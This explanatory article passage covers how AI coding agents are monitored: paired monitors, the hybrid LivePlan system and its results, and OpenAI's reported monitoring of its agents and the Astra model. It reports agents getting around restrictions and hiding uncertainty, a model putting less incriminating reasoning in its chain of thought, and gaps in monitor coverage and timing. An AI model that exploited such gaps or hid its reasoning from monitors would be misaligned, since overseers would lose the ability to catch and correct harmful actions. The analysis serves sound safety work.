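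Requiring both monitors to agree has the opposite effect. If their errors were independent, about 100 false alarms would remain, but the pair would catch 81 harmful actions instead of 90. If B repeated 30% of A's false alarms, 3,000 would remain. Whether a second monitor helps therefore depends on how developers combine the two verdicts, and on how often the monitors miss the same harmful actions and how often they raise the same false alarms, which developers have to measure separately.

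### Combining rules with a language model

Hybrid designs use fixed rules for what rules can check and a language model for the rest. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, a hybrid monitor for agents that repair software. Its fixed rules look for ten signs of trouble, such as repeating the same action or submitting a repair without testing it. The system may ask a language model for advice only after a rule fires, so the model cannot raise a false alarm before then.

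The researchers separated detection from advice because a model asked to do both tends to look for something to correct. In one of their examples, another system's language model told an agent to edit a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never repaired the fault, although it had solved the same problem without advice.

They compared LivePlan with simpler versions on a set of difficult repairs. The figures are the shares of problems solved.

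| Agent's model | No monitor | Rules with standard advice | Language model every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Part of the gain over the unmonitored agent may come simply from getting advice from a stronger model. Comparing LivePlan with regular checks every five steps is fairer because both used the same adviser. LivePlan did better than regular checks with all three agents, but cost more in two of the three cases.

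LivePlan addresses wasted effort rather than harm. To avoid stalling the agent, it lets the next action proceed after a set number of consecutive interventions. This would be dangerous in a safety monitor, because an agent that kept trying to delete a database would eventually succeed.

Using rules to decide when to call the language model also limits coverage. Suppose rules flag 80 of the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example and 5% of the harmless ones. A language model then reads only the flagged actions and judges 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones to be harmful. It reads about 50,000 actions instead of a million and raises about 5,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. But the system catches only 72 harmful actions, compared with 90 if the language model read everything, because it never reads the 20 that the rules missed.

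Letting the rules and the language model act separately is safer when the potential harm is serious. A permission list can block every deletion of a live database while the language model reads everything else. The system then doesn't depend on the language model to catch actions that people could specify in advance. This takes more computation, since the model has to read all the traffic. Rabanser and colleagues suggest adjusting the alarm threshold to the importance of the task, how easily people could undo the action, and the risk that has built up during the session. A monitor could then stop an irreversible payment on weak evidence but allow a doubtful edit to a draft.

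### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* summarises the company's account from March 2026. Each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions or hiding uncertainty, affected less than 1% of traffic. Less than 0.1% of agent activity was still unmonitored, and IT Brief UK reports that these gaps were mainly in custom or local setups. In standard setups, the monitor read the whole conversation, including tool calls and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).

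A monitor that reads 99.9% of the traffic can still miss more than 0.1% of harmful actions. If harmful actions were spread evenly, the unread traffic would contain one in 1,000 of them. If the unread traffic came from custom setups that were 50 times as risky as ordinary ones, it would contain about one in 21. The monitor can also misjudge what it reads. Blockchain News' *OpenAI GPT-5.4 monitors AI agents misalignment* reports that the monitor caught every case that employees had independently reported. This is encouraging, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle misbehaviour.

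The monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes after they ended, according to the same report. An alarm at that point can help people repair the damage or improve the model, but it comes too late to prevent harm the action has already done. AI News reports that OpenAI planned to move towards blocking the riskiest actions before they run.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, and monitoring an additional layer. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, makes the same point more strongly: "There is no substitute for this."

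The arithmetic of rare harm partly supports that order. Halving the number of harmful actions prevents as much harm as halving the monitor's misses and adds no false alarms, but it makes true alarms rarer. In the earlier example, reviewers would find 45 true alarms among about 10,000 and might dismiss alarms more quickly. The monitor's coverage could also change when the model changes, as it did in the driving simulator.

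In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved half as often or the monitor caught half as large a share of its misbehaviour, though OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better aligned.

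OpenAI's Astra model is hard to monitor partly because some of its reasoning is no longer in ordinary language, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's own model card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI's statements understate this decrease.

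A monitor that relies on an agent's chain of thought gets its evidence from the agent it is checking. This resembles the car whose monitor chip and main processor relied on the same converted pedal signals, except that the agent's training can change what it writes. Logs of tool calls are more independent if separate software records them, because they show what the agent did regardless of how it explained its actions. They reveal less about its intentions, so a monitor that uses only these logs may not detect a problem until a harmful action has begun.

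OpenAI also relies on barriers that don't interpret the agent's reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI said it required its strictest security for work on Astra and on models for cybersecurity, and that many training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection against misuse by customers, including training the model to refuse, automatic classifiers and later analysis of suspicious activity. Fixed barriers need testing too, since OpenAI's network filters turned out to have gaps in 2026.

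The *Safety overview* gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or record of outages for the monitor. Outages could matter as much as unread traffic. A monitor that is down for nine hours a year is unavailable about 0.1% of the time. During an outage, a company could let the agents continue with tasks that people can easily undo and hold everything else until the monitor is working again, instead of letting the agents carry on unchecked or stopping them all.
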